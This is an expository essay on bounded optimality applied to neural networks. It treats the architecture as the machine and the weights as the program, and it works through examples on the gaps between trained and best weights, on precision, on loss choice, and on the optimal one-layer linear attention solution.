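# Bounded optimality for neural network architectures, and whether gradient training reaches it

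## What bounded optimality means and how a neural network fits the definition

A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that the same machine could run would do better at the same task. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s for systems that have to act within a time limit, but it also applies to neural networks. A neural network consists of a fixed arrangement of arithmetic steps and a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Here, the arrangement is the machine and the weights are the program. An automatic procedure called training usually sets the weights, adjusting them bit by bit until the network does well on examples. In general, nothing guarantees that training ends at the best weights the arrangement allows.

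When a small trained network does tolerably well on a task, usually nobody knows whether different weights would let the same network do better. In one case, a 2026 experiment at MIT showed that they would. Researchers trained a network with 20,486 weights to play a miniature version of the arcade game Breakout by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). After 500 million steps, the best of several runs scored 25. The researchers also asked a language model, GPT-6 Astra, to write weights for the same network directly, with no training and no tools, and the result scored 517. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports three repeats of the writing, which scored 514, 550 and 307. The network could therefore score more than 500 with the right weights, but the training runs had ended far below that.

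That counts against those training runs more than against training in general. Goworek and colleagues think the baseline was probably weak, and they cite carefully tuned training elsewhere that reached about 679, possibly under different conditions. Training did better at recognising handwritten digits, where a trained network of similar shape gets 96.7% right and the versions that Astra wrote averaged 49.6%. Each of these scores is only a lower bound on what the best weights could achieve. Without an upper bound or a proof, one can show that a network falls short of the best its machine can do, but not that it has reached it.

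### The definitions of 1995

Russell and Subramanian (1995) defined bounded optimality precisely in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They begin by describing the agent from the outside. An agent receives percepts, which are its inputs, and takes actions. Its *agent function* $f$ assigns an action to every possible history of percepts, and the action may be "do nothing" while the agent is still computing. The environment $E$ is a set of states, with one rule for how actions change the state and another for which percept each state produces. A utility function scores the whole resulting course of events. The designer chooses this function, and the agent need not represent it.

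Next comes the inside. An *architecture* $M$ is a fixed interpreter. At each tick of the clock it takes the program, the program's internal state and the latest percept, executes a finite number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action. $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs that $M$ can run. Each program $l$ in that set, running on $M$, produces some agent function, which Russell and Subramanian write as $Agent(l, M)$. The functions obtainable in this way are the *feasible* ones:

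$$Feasible(M) = \{ f : f = Agent(l, M) \text{ for some } l \in \mathcal{L}_M \}$$

Feasibility is much stricter than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output, but it is feasible on $M$ only if some program on $M$ returns that output when it is due.

The value $V(l, M, E)$ of a program is the utility of what happens when $M$ runs $l$ in $E$. If the designer faces a probability distribution over environments, the value is the expected utility. A *bounded-optimal* program is then one with the highest value among those the machine can run:

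$$l_{opt} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E)$$

The formula puts no condition on how the program works. The program may plan, look up answers in a table, or follow a rule of thumb that happens to suit the environment.

Russell and Subramanian contrast bounded optimality with three older notions of rationality, using the example of playing tournament chess against human grandmasters on an ordinary personal computer.

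*Perfect rationality* means always taking the action with the highest expected utility. Formally, it is the same maximization, but over all agent functions instead of only the feasible ones. A perfectly rational chess player makes the best move without using up the clock, which no program on the computer does. *Calculative rationality* requires only that the program eventually return what would have been the right choice when it started. A program that searches every line of play to the end qualifies, but it may take $10^{50}$ times too long and lose on time. *Metalevel rationality* means choosing the best computation for each decision, such as which positions to examine before the time for the move runs out. But choosing the computation also takes time, and is often harder than finding the move.

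Bounded optimality avoids all of this by maximizing over whole programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory holds $2^{26}$ bits, so it can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Few of them play legal chess, but because the set is finite, at least one has the best expected score under tournament conditions. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, describes the best program as a single program or a small class of equivalent ones. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, call the standard "attainable by its very definition", which is true in that the program exists and the machine can run it. This does not guarantee that anyone can find it, and Russell and Subramanian did not claim to know the best chess program for their 8-megabyte computer.

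The idea has roots in the work of the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that real decision-makers have limited time and limited powers of deliberation. He studied "satisficing", or taking the first option that is good enough. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed maximizing expected utility with the costs of deliberation included. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) used the name "bounded optimality" for a system that selects, from its available reasoning strategies, the one with the highest value after subtracting the cost of computing. This is closer to choosing a strategy for each problem than to choosing a whole program.

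Some cases are small enough to solve completely. In one model of Russell and Subramanian's, a program is a sequence of decision rules. Each rule has a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from following its recommendation. When the deadline arrives, the agent follows the best recommendation it has so far. Suppose three rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a known deadline of 8 seconds, the best program runs the 7-second rule alone and earns 0.7. If the deadline instead falls uniformly at random between 0 and 10 seconds, the 7-second rule finishes in time with probability 0.3, so that program earns an average of 0.21. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule earns $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The 5-second rule alone also earns 0.25, and no sequence does better. So the best program depends on the task as well as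 on the machine, and there can be more than one.

The 1995 paper uses neural networks as the rules in a simulated mail sorter that reads postal codes. It describes each network only by its speed and accuracy. To ask whether a network is itself bounded-optimal, we have to treat its architecture as the machine.

### Layers, attention and training

A network consists of *layers* of units, and every unit in a layer receives the same list of numbers. Each unit multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. *Depth* is the number of layers, *width* is the number of units in a layer (or, in a transformer, the number of values it carries for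 each position), and *precision* is the number of bits that store each value. One run from input to output is a *forward pass*.

Large language models use a particular architecture, the *transformer*, which Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, set out in full. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers that also encodes the token's position. The layers then update these vectors. The characteristic step is *attention*, through which each position draws information from others. Three matrices of weights turn the vector at position $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The match between position $i$'s query and position $j$'s key gives a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one:

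$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{key}}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad y_i = W^{(O)} \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d_{key}$ is the length of the keys and $W^{(O)}$ is another weight matrix. A layer usually runs several such attention steps, called heads, in parallel. It adds their outputs to the vector at position $i$, then applies a small feedforward network to each position's vector separately. In transformers that generate text, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

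The shares $\alpha_{ij}$ are also called "attention weights", which can be confusing because they change with every input. The program's weights are the entries of the matrices, which are set during training and then stay fixed. A transformer can still pick up a new task from examples in its input, because its layers carry information from the examples to the position where it makes the prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines this *in-context learning* as something a fixed predictor does, with only the intermediate vectors changing.

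Training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how bad an output is. For prediction the usual choice is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to what actually came next. A probability of one half costs 1 bit and a probability of one eighth costs 3. The average over the whole data distribution is the population loss $L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists how steeply the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and every step moves the weights the opposite way:

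$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The step size $\eta$ is a small positive number. In practice the training program estimates the gradient from a limited set of examples. It starts from a *random initialization*, typically small random weights, because units that started identical would receive identical updates and stay identical.

A *global minimum* is a setting of the weights with the lowest possible loss. A *local minimum* is a setting that no small change improves, although a distant setting may be better. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current weights, so it can stop at a local minimum that is not global.

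### The network as machine, the weights as program

With that vocabulary each part of the 1995 definition has a counterpart.

| Russell and Subramanian | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Architecture $M$ | Layer types, depth, width, precision and number of forward passes, with the weights left open |
| Program $l$ | One setting of the weights |
| Programs $\mathcal{L}_M$ | All settings of the weights at the given precision |
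| Feasible functions | All input–output functions that some setting of the weights computes |
| Environment $E$ | The distribution of inputs and correct outputs |
| Utility | The loss with its sign reversed |
| Perfectly rational agent function | The best predictor with no limit on computation |
| Bounded-optimal program $l_{opt}$ | The weights with the lowest population loss, a global minimum |

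The set of programs is again finite. If each of the Breakout network's 20,486 weights takes 32 bits, there are $2^{655{,}552}$ possible settings. Many of them compute the same function, since swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the output. If one setting is best, many others are therefore usually just as good. Mathematicians often let the weights be arbitrary real numbers instead, which makes proofs easier but removes the guarantee that a best setting exists, because the loss may keep falling as the weights grow without bound.

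When a network makes a separate prediction for each example, its output on one example does not affect the next, so the environment is simpler than in the general definition. Russell and Subramanian call such environments episodic. In Breakout, however, the network's moves change what it receives next, so the value of a program is its score over whole games.

We partly choose what counts as part of the machine. *Bounded optimality*, an undated page on Horvitz's website, notes that different sets of constraints define different classes of bounded optimality. A trained network may be optimal when width and depth are fixed but not when only the total number of weights is fixed.

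The kind of limit also changes when the definition is applied to a neural network. In the 1995 setting the limit is time, or, as Russell puts it in the 2017 talk, how much computation the machine completes before the world changes. For a network of fixed depth, the limits that matter are depth, width and precision. It performs the same steps on easy and hard inputs of equal length, and it cannot stop early or continue. *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025) contrasts this fixed amount of computation with the behavior of people, who fall back on heuristics or look for more information when a question is ambiguous. If a network's running time grows with its size, as in one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a deadline also limits its size.

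Depth, width and precision are not interchangeable. Depth sets how many operations a network can perform in sequence, each using the result of the last. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that a transformer with a constant number of layers performs only a constant number of attention operations in sequence, and that extra width mainly adds room for intermediate values. Precision matters only in whether it stays constant or grows with the length of the input. These results describe behavior as inputs grow longer, but at any particular input length a wider network may well compute things that a narrower one cannot.

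A language model can do more computation than its depth allows in one forward pass by writing intermediate tokens before its answer, which is called *chain of thought*. The model adds each new token to its input and runs another forward pass. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) stresses that without such tokens, all the computation has to fit into one pass. The description of the machine should therefore include the number of forward passes. If the model may also choose how many tokens to write, a problem similar to the 1995 one returns, because the best program then has to determine when to stop.

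Another difference is how the program is chosen. Russell and Subramanian mostly use an algorithm to construct the best program and prove that it is best, though they include a theorem on learning a program that is close to the best. A trained network gets its weights from gradient descent, which is not part of the definition of bounded optimality.

An optimum of this kind can still help to explain behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths describe *resource-rational analysis*, in which a psychologist states the problem that a part of human thinking solves, posits the available mental operations and the resources they use, derives the algorithm that best balances accuracy against resource use, and compares its predictions with what people do. They offer this as a method for generating models and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric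 Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains trained transformers in a similar spirit, as carrying out Bayesian updating within the constraints of attention.

### Three predictors to keep apart

The *Bayes-optimal predictor* is the best possible predictor given the data distribution, with no limit on computation. It belongs to the task alone and stays the same whatever the network. The *best program* is the bounded-optimal one, so it belongs to the task and the architecture together. The *trained program* is the setting of the weights at which a particular training run ended. Their population losses always stand in this order:

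$$L(\text{Bayes-optimal}) \le L(\text{best program}) \le L(\text{trained program})$$

Either inequality may be an equality. Confusion arises because researchers can often compute the Bayes-optimal loss and can always estimate the trained network's loss, but the middle quantity is hard to determine. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) notes that training with unlimited data and capacity would produce the Bayesian prediction, and treats which architectures can approximate that prediction as a separate, empirical question.

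In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers to predict sequences made of 16 labels. Each label stands for a pair of symbols that change independently, each depending only on its own previous value. The table that matches pairs to labels is hidden and changes from one sequence to the next, so a good predictor has to work out the table from the sequence itself. Feder and Urbanke measured *regret*, the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows how each sequence is generated. The Bayes-optimal predictor also has to infer the hidden details, and after 1,024 tokens its regret was 0.038 bits. Two eight-layer transformers had a regret of about 0.040. Two two-layer transformers had 0.143 and 0.134, slightly worse than the 0.124 of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pair structure.

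If the task is that one prediction, the best eight-layer program has a regret between 0.038 and 0.040 bits, so training came within about 0.002 bits of the best that eight layers allow. We can establish this without deriving the best program. For two layers, the same reasoning puts the best program's regret between 0.038 and 0.134 bits. The eight-layer models also trained on four times as many sequences, so their lower regret does not show that the smaller models needed more depth. Two layers may be unable to do much better than 0.134, or training may have failed to find much better two-layer weights.

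## Stating the machine, the task and the measure

Even for a two-layer transformer, the best program is undefined until we specify how many bits represent each number, the input format, how often each input occurs and how errors are scored. Changing any of these can change which weights are best.

A made-up network with one weight makes this easy to check. It receives a number $x$ and returns $wx$. The input is 1 or 2 with equal probability, the correct output is $x^2$, and the loss is the squared error. The population loss is then

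$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2w-4)^2$$

which is lowest at $w = 1.8$, where it equals 0.40. The Bayes-optimal predictor returns $x^2$ and has a loss of zero. Each row of the table below changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Best weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $w = 1.8$ | 0.40 |
| The weight must be a whole number | $w = 2$ | 0.50 |
| The weight may not exceed 1 | $w = 1$ | 2.00 |
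| The network may add a constant $b$ | $w = 3$, $b = -2$ | 0 |
| It may add a constant, but $b$ must equal $w$ | $w = b \approx 1.08$ | 0.96 |
| The network receives $x^2$ instead of $x$ | $w = 1$ | 0 |
| The input is 1 nine times in ten | $w \approx 1.31$ | 0.28 |
| The loss is the absolute error | $w = 2$ | 0.50 (in other units) |

Real networks have the same sensitivities, though there the effects are harder to calculate.

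### Choices about the machine

Fewer bits of precision usually make the best program worse, and sometimes one bit determines whether a task is possible. Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026), in *Every Bit Counts*, studied one-layer transformers that check whether two strings of bits are identical. For every $p$, they constructed a version of the task that such a transformer can solve with $p$ bits of precision but not with $p-1$, whatever its weights. Better training therefore cannot produce a solution at $p-1$ bits. The result relies on a particular way of encoding the strings and covers only one-layer transformers.

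In an experiment cited by Chakrabarti and colleagues, rounding the intermediate values of the trained language model BERT to 8 bits lowered its average accuracy on a set of language tasks from 84.06% to 79.61%. This compares a program with a rounded copy of itself, and the best 8-bit program may well be better than that copy. Further training at low precision can sometimes recover the lost accuracy.

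Long inputs make precision more important. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that with a constant number of bits, a position cannot attend equally to $n$ others as $n$ keeps growing, because each one's share, $1/n$, eventually rounds to zero. Even a chain of thought whose length grows with the logarithm of the input length does not remove the limits of constant precision. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) proves that a transformer of constant depth and width can add integers of any length if the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length.

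The rounding rules are part of the machine too. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) specifies a finite set of numbers and a rule for rounding the result of every operation to a number in that set, including results too large for it. In rounded arithmetic, the order of additions can change the sum, and *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* uses this to compute nonlinear functions in parts of a network that would otherwise be linear. A program that relies on this could fail on hardware that adds in a different order.

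*Weight tying* means using the same weights in two places. A language model has an embedding matrix that turns tokens into vectors and an unembedding matrix that turns the final vector into scores for the next token, and many models use one matrix for both. An untied model can always set its two matrices equal, so at the same width and depth its best program is at least as good as the tied model's. This doesn't follow when the two models have the same number of parameters, because the tied model can use the parameters it saves for extra width or layers. Tying can save a large share of the parameters. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two matrices hold 73.4% of the parameters of Pythia 70M, a small language model, but only about 9.2% at 2.8 billion parameters.

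Tying also affects which weights training reaches. In a tied version of the one-billion-parameter model OLMo, Lopardo and colleagues found that the shared matrix resembled an untied output matrix (similarity 0.72 after alignment) more than an untied input matrix (0.53). Early in training, the output side contributed much larger gradients. Scaling up the input side's gradients reduced the bias, so some of what tied models lose in practice may come from training and not from the constraint. An intermediate scheme, in *onóna* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026), uses two tables, feeds their average into the transformer and mixes the two output distributions they define. It lowered validation loss in 11 of 12 comparisons at matched token budgets, but it requires an extra table and an extra output step. These are losses of trained programs, and the best programs for each scheme might rank differently.

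Position vectors belong to the program if training adjusts them, and to the machine if the designer fixes them. A learned table can reproduce any fixed pattern, so at the lengths it covers, the best program with a learned table is at least as good as the best with a fixed pattern. The table has no entries beyond the longest training sequence, as *Theoretical Analysis of Positional Encodings in Transformer Models* (2025) notes. Other transformers encode only the distance between two positions. Suppose distance affects only the attention scores, and every token in the input is the same. Then the value vectors are identical, so any weighted average of them is the same, and the output cannot vary with position. Whatever its weights, this machine cannot label the first quarter of such an input differently from the rest. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?*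 (2025) describes a more general proof of the limitation and a modified architecture that avoids it.

The number of forward passes matters, as explained earlier. A *looped* transformer, which applies the same block of layers several times, is an intermediate case. It performs as many sequential steps as a deeper network but has the parameter count of a shallow one. The deeper network could reproduce the looped one by giving all its blocks the same weights, so its best program is at least as good as the looped transformer's.

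Comparisons at a fixed number of parameters also need a rule about which numbers count. A tied matrix could count once or twice, and a designer's constants might not count at all. This matters in contests such as the one for the smallest transformer that adds ten-digit numbers. If constants are free, a designer can move the program into the machine by encoding it in them. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* describes an extreme case, in which a separately designed network for each input length could hard-code answers that no algorithm can compute. Its theorems therefore require one simple algorithm to construct all the networks.

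### The loss, the data and the input format

The loss is part of the task, and it can determine how much depth the best program needs. Kim (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Training*, considers language models that write code with the help of a filter. At each step a separate analysis rules out invalid tokens, such as undefined variable names, and the software rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to one. The usual loss, $-\log p$, is called *cross-entropy*. If $S$ is the set of allowed tokens and $y$ is the correct one, it splits into two parts:

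$$-\log p(y) = -\log p(S) \;-\; \log \frac{p(y)}{p(S)}$$

The first part penalizes probability on tokens that the filter would remove anyway. Kim's *constraint-aware* loss drops it and keeps only the second.

In one of Kim's tasks, the input contains an arithmetic formula and a tag. The remainder when the formula's value is divided by 5 determines which of five groups of variable names is allowed, and the tag determines how often each name in the group occurs. Under the constraint-aware loss, a network can ignore the formula. It gives every group the tag's frequencies, the filter removes the four disallowed groups, and the remaining probabilities are correct. Under cross-entropy, the network has to evaluate the formula itself.

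The proof is short. If a network gives a wrong group at least as much probability as the right one, the right group's probability is at most one half, so the loss on that input is at least $\log 2$ above that of the ideal prediction. A network whose average excess loss is at most $\epsilon$ can therefore pick the wrong group on at most a fraction $\epsilon / \log 2$ of inputs. Its depth must be at least the smallest at which some choice of weights identifies the group that reliably. The theorem doesn't give this minimum depth, which depends on the analysis and needs a separate proof.

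Kim also trained transformers with 2, 4 and 8 layers on this task. With cross-entropy, the excess loss fell from 1.1 nats at 2 layers to 0.53 at 8 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With the constraint-aware loss, it was about 0.00003 nats at every depth.

The loss affects the required width as well. If the allowed set can be any $m$ tokens out of a pool of at least $2m+1$, the final vector needs $2m$ entries for cross-entropy but only $m-1$ for the constraint-aware loss. In an experiment with $m = 12$, these thresholds were 24 and 11. Constraint-aware training reached an excess loss of 0.0004 nats at width 11. Cross-entropy training still had an excess loss of 0.18 nats at width 32 and 0.05 at width 64, although both widths exceeded its threshold. The constraint-aware loss makes sense only if the filter will also run when the model is in use, and in that case the filter should count as part of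 the machine.

These requirements also depend on the data. The loss is an average, and Kim notes that a network can fail on rare inputs and still be accurate overall. If long formulas are rare, the best shallow program may be almost as good as the best deep one.

The input format can matter just as much. If the variable name `x1` is a single token, the model chooses among all allowed names at once. If it is two tokens, `x` and then `1`, the model makes two smaller choices, and the width theorem may give a lower requirement or not apply. Blank filler tokens also change what a transformer can compute, since they give it more positions in which to compute in parallel without changing any weights.

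### Three gaps between a trained network and the ideal

With the machine and the task fixed, the excess loss of a trained network splits into three parts. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, introduced this decomposition by adding a term for imperfect optimization to an older one with two terms. Let $\theta^*$ be the best program, $\hat\theta_n$ the weights with the lowest loss on a training sample of $n$ examples, and $\theta_T$ the weights at which training ended. Then

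$$L(\theta_T) - L_{\text{Bayes}} = \underbrace{L(\theta^*) - L_{\text{Bayes}}}_{\text{architecture gap}} + \underbrace{L(\hat\theta_n) - L(\theta^*)}_{\text{sample gap}} + \underbrace{L(\theta_T) - L(\hat\theta_n)}_{\text{training gap}}$$

All the losses here are population losses. Bottou and Bousquet call the three terms approximation, estimation and optimization error, and average them over possible training samples.

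For example, the one-weight network has an architecture gap of 0.40. Suppose the training sample has three examples, with inputs 1, 1 and 2. The best weight for that sample is $5/3$, which has a population loss of 0.444, so the sample gap is 0.044. If training starts at $w = 0$ and takes one gradient step with step size $\eta = 0.225$, it ends at $w = 1.5$, where the population loss is 0.625, so the training gap is 0.181. The three gaps add up to 0.625, which is the whole excess over the Bayes loss of zero.

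The training gap can be negative. With inputs 1, 2 and 2, the best weight for the sample is about 1.89, which has a population loss of 0.42. A run that starts at zero and happens to stop at 1.8 has found the best program because it did not finish fitting its sample. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) avoids negative values by measuring optimization error on the training sample. The sum of the terms is then only an upper bound on the total, and it counts the statistical error twice.

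For a real network, one can usually measure only the total, because each gap involves $\theta^*$ or $\hat\theta_n$, which nobody knows in general. But any better program for the same machine puts tighter bounds on the gaps. If someone found a weight with a loss of 0.45 in the example, the architecture gap could be at most 0.45, and the other two gaps together would be at least 0.175.

Training on several independent samples shows roughly how much the sample matters. Kim trained 16 cross-entropy models on separate samples of 2.4 million examples each. After filtering, their average excess loss was about 0.028 nats, of which 0.026 came from differences between the models' predictions. With 36 million examples, the contribution from these differences fell to 0.007 nats. This contribution only approximates the sample gap, because the training was imperfect.

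A larger network usually has a smaller architecture gap, and the standard theory predicts that it also has a larger sample gap. That prediction is unreliable for modern networks. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that for some architectures used in practice, the theory suggests, but does not prove, that learning should be impossible.

Unlimited fresh data removes the sample gap, which arises because the best weights for a finite sample partly fit its chance features, such as the extra 1 in the example above. If every training step uses new examples, there is no fixed sample to overfit, and each step's gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population loss. The excess loss then consists of the architecture gap and the training gap. A real run still stops after finitely many examples, and any excess loss due to stopping counts towards the training gap. Removing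 the sample gap is a good reason to study made-up tasks, for which a computer can keep generating data.

### When the minimum is out of reach

So far this has assumed that a best program exists, as Bottou and Bousquet also assume. With real-valued weights it may not. Suppose a network has to return 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, and has two ReLU units at its disposal. It can compute

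$$\mathrm{ReLU}(nx + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(nx)$$

which rises from 0 to 1 between $-1/n$ and 0. For inputs spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, the expected squared error is $1/(6n)$. A larger $n$ is always better, but no finite $n$ brings the error to zero, because the network's output is continuous and the target jumps.

Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, prove that this kind of failure is widespread. For a fixed architecture and any of the usual nonlinear functions, some targets have no best approximation in average error. Any sequence of networks that approaches the lowest possible error for such a target must have weights that grow without limit. *Best k-layer neural network approximations* (2019) gives an example with a two-layer ReLU network and only six data points. The problem arises routinely with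 cross-entropy, because softmax cannot give any token a probability of exactly 1 with finite scores.

A limit on the size of the weights guarantees that a best program exists for ordinary continuous losses, though its weights may lie at the limit. Finite precision also guarantees a best program, but which program is best may depend on where the number format rounds a probability up to 1. A more useful question is often whether a network's loss is within some $\epsilon$ of the *infimum*, the lowest value that the loss can approach but may never reach. This test should compare losses rather than weights. Petersen and colleagues also show that two networks can compute almost the same function even when no weights for one are close to any weights for the other.

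### Allowing a constant factor

Strict optimality may also be too much to ask. Russell and Subramanian compare it with the analysis of sorting algorithms, where computer scientists care about how running time grows and ignore small constant savings. They define *asymptotic bounded optimality* in the same spirit. In the average-case version, a program $l$ qualifies if there is some constant $k$ such that, for every program $l'$,

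$$V(l, kM, E) \ge V(l', M, E)$$

where $kM$ is the machine $M$ made $k$ times faster, or given $k$ times the memory. The worst-case version requires the same of the lowest value over all environments of a given complexity, once the complexity is large enough.

The three decision rules from the previous section provide an example. With the random deadline, the best program earned 0.25. Russell and Subramanian construct a "universal" program that does not depend on the deadline's distribution. It runs the 2-second rule twice and then the 7-second rule, and earns only 0.16 on the original machine, so it is not bounded-optimal there. On a machine four times as fast, it finishes the 7-second rule after 2.75 seconds and earns 0.55, more than the best program earned on the original machine.

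For a network of fixed depth, the natural counterpart of a faster machine is a larger network. Weights trained for one width do not fit another, so it makes more sense to apply the definition to a training recipe that produces weights at every size. The recipe would be optimal up to a factor $k$ if the network it trains at $k$ times the size does at least as well as the best program at the original size.

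The factor has to refer to a particular resource. Doubling the width of a transformer roughly quadruples the number of weights in its layers, since most of their matrices grow in both dimensions. Doubling the depth also allows more sequential steps, which may make different programs possible. A factor of two in precision would be too coarse to show the one-bit thresholds that Chakrabarti and colleagues found.

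In Kim's width experiment, 32 was the smallest width at which cross-entropy training found an output layer that could represent the sampled targets. That is 1.33 times the theoretical minimum of 24. Training falls much further short when judged by loss. The best program at width 24 would have almost no excess loss if the layers below could supply the right vectors, but training did not get the loss that low even at width 64.

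The factor must also be modest, because a large enough network can memorize any finite task. Russell and Subramanian likewise rule out an "enormous" $k$. They speculate that good designs stay good over a fairly wide range of machine sizes, unless the machine is so small that slight changes alter the best design. The small networks that are easiest to analyze may fall under that exception.

### What a claim of bounded optimality must specify

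The optimizer is not on this list because it chooses the program, though one can argue that it is part of the machine.

- The architecture, including depth, width, shared weights and the treatment of positions
- The number format, the rounding rules and any limit on the size of the weights
- The number of forward passes, and any filter or other software that processes the output
- The input format and the data distribution, including the range of input lengths
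- The loss
- The tolerance, either as an amount of loss or as a factor in a named resource

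## Deriving the best program exactly: one layer of linear attention

Several groups have worked out the best program exactly for a single layer of attention with the softmax removed, where the task is to infer a linear relationship from examples in the input. They derived the best weights and the error that remains when the network uses them, and proved that training finds these weights under some conditions.

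### The task and the machine

Each input sequence contains $n$ example pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, followed by a query $x_q$ whose $y$ the network has to predict. Every $x$ is a list of $d$ independent numbers from the standard normal distribution. A hidden list of $d$ coefficients, $w$, connects inputs to outputs:

$$y_i = w \cdot x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The noise $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero and variance $s$. The coefficients $w$ are also drawn from the standard normal distribution, with new ones for every sequence, so the network can't store them in its weights and has to estimate them from the examples. The loss is the squared error. The number of examples in each sequence is $n$, but the number of training sequences is unlimited, so there is no sample gap.

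The Bayes-optimal predictor for this task is *ridge regression*, a version of least squares that penalizes large coefficients. It estimates

$$\hat w = (X^\top X + sI)^{-1} X^\top y$$

and predicts $\hat w \cdot x_q$. The rows of the matrix $X$ are the example inputs, and $y$ lists their outputs. With normally distributed coefficients and noise, $\hat w$ is the mean of $w$ given the examples, so no other predictor has a lower expected squared error.

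When $d = 1$, the formula becomes $\sum x_i y_i / (\sum x_i^2 + s)$. Computing the numerator requires only multiplication and addition, but it must then be divided by a denominator that differs from one sequence to the next. When $d > 1$, this division becomes a matrix inversion.

*Linear attention* cannot do this. It leaves out the softmax and multiplies each value vector by the raw score. Each example is one token, a vector of $d+1$ numbers with $x_i$ above $y_i$, and the query token is $x_q$ above a zero. There is one head and no feedforward network, and a vector $h$ reads the prediction off the last position. The whole forward pass reduces to

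$$\hat y = a^\top G M \begin{pmatrix} x_q \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \sum_{i=1}^n \begin{pmatrix} x_i \\ y_i \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_i \\ y_i \end{pmatrix}^\top$$

where $a = W_V^\top h$ and $M = W_K^\top W_Q$ combine the trained matrices. The examples enter only through $G$, a table of sums of products such as $\sum x_i y_i$ and $\sum y_i^2$. The layer can weight these sums and add them up, but it cannot divide one by another.

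### Why the best program is one step of gradient descent

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that every global minimum of the population loss computes the same function:

$$\hat y = \eta \sum_{i=1}^n y_i \, (x_i \cdot x_q)$$

The formula above is the prediction of a linear model after one step of gradient descent. Suppose we fit the model's coefficients $v$ to the examples by minimizing $\tfrac12 \sum (v \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$, starting from $v = 0$. The gradient at $v = 0$ is $-\sum y_i x_i$, so one step of size $\eta$ gives $v = \eta \sum y_i x_i$. Taking the dot product with $x_q$ gives the formula. This step happens inside a single forward pass and is separate from any gradient descent used to train the network.

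The proof starts from the fact that the layer's prediction is linear in the query. For any setting of the weights, it equals $u \cdot x_q$ for some vector $u$ computed from the examples. Mahankali and colleagues show that the loss is then

$$L = C + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert u - \hat w \rVert^2$$

This follows from splitting the error into the error of ridge regression and the difference between the two predictions. Ridge regression predicts the mean of $y$ given everything in the input, so its error is uncorrelated with that difference, and the cross term averages to zero. Averaging over standard normal queries turns the squared difference in predictions into a squared distance between $u$ and $\hat w$. The constant $C$ is the loss of ridge regression, which is Bayes-optimal, so the second term is the excess over the Bayes-optimal loss. The smallest possible value of this term is the architecture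 gap.

The next step replaces $\hat w$, which the layer can't compute, with $\eta X^\top y$, which it can. Mahankali and colleagues prove that for the right $\eta$ this changes the loss only by a constant:

$$L = C_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert u - \eta X^\top y \rVert^2$$

The difference between $\hat w$ and $\eta X^\top y$ is uncorrelated with everything the layer can produce, so no setting of the weights can capture any of it.

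This follows from two symmetries. If $w$ and all the noise change sign, every $y_i$ changes sign, and the new sequence is as likely as the old one. This cancels the contributions of $\sum x_i x_i^\top$ and $\sum y_i^2$, leaving only $\sum y_i x_i$. Rotating all the inputs also leaves their distribution unchanged, so one number $\eta$ is enough to match the ridge solution as well as possible in every direction.

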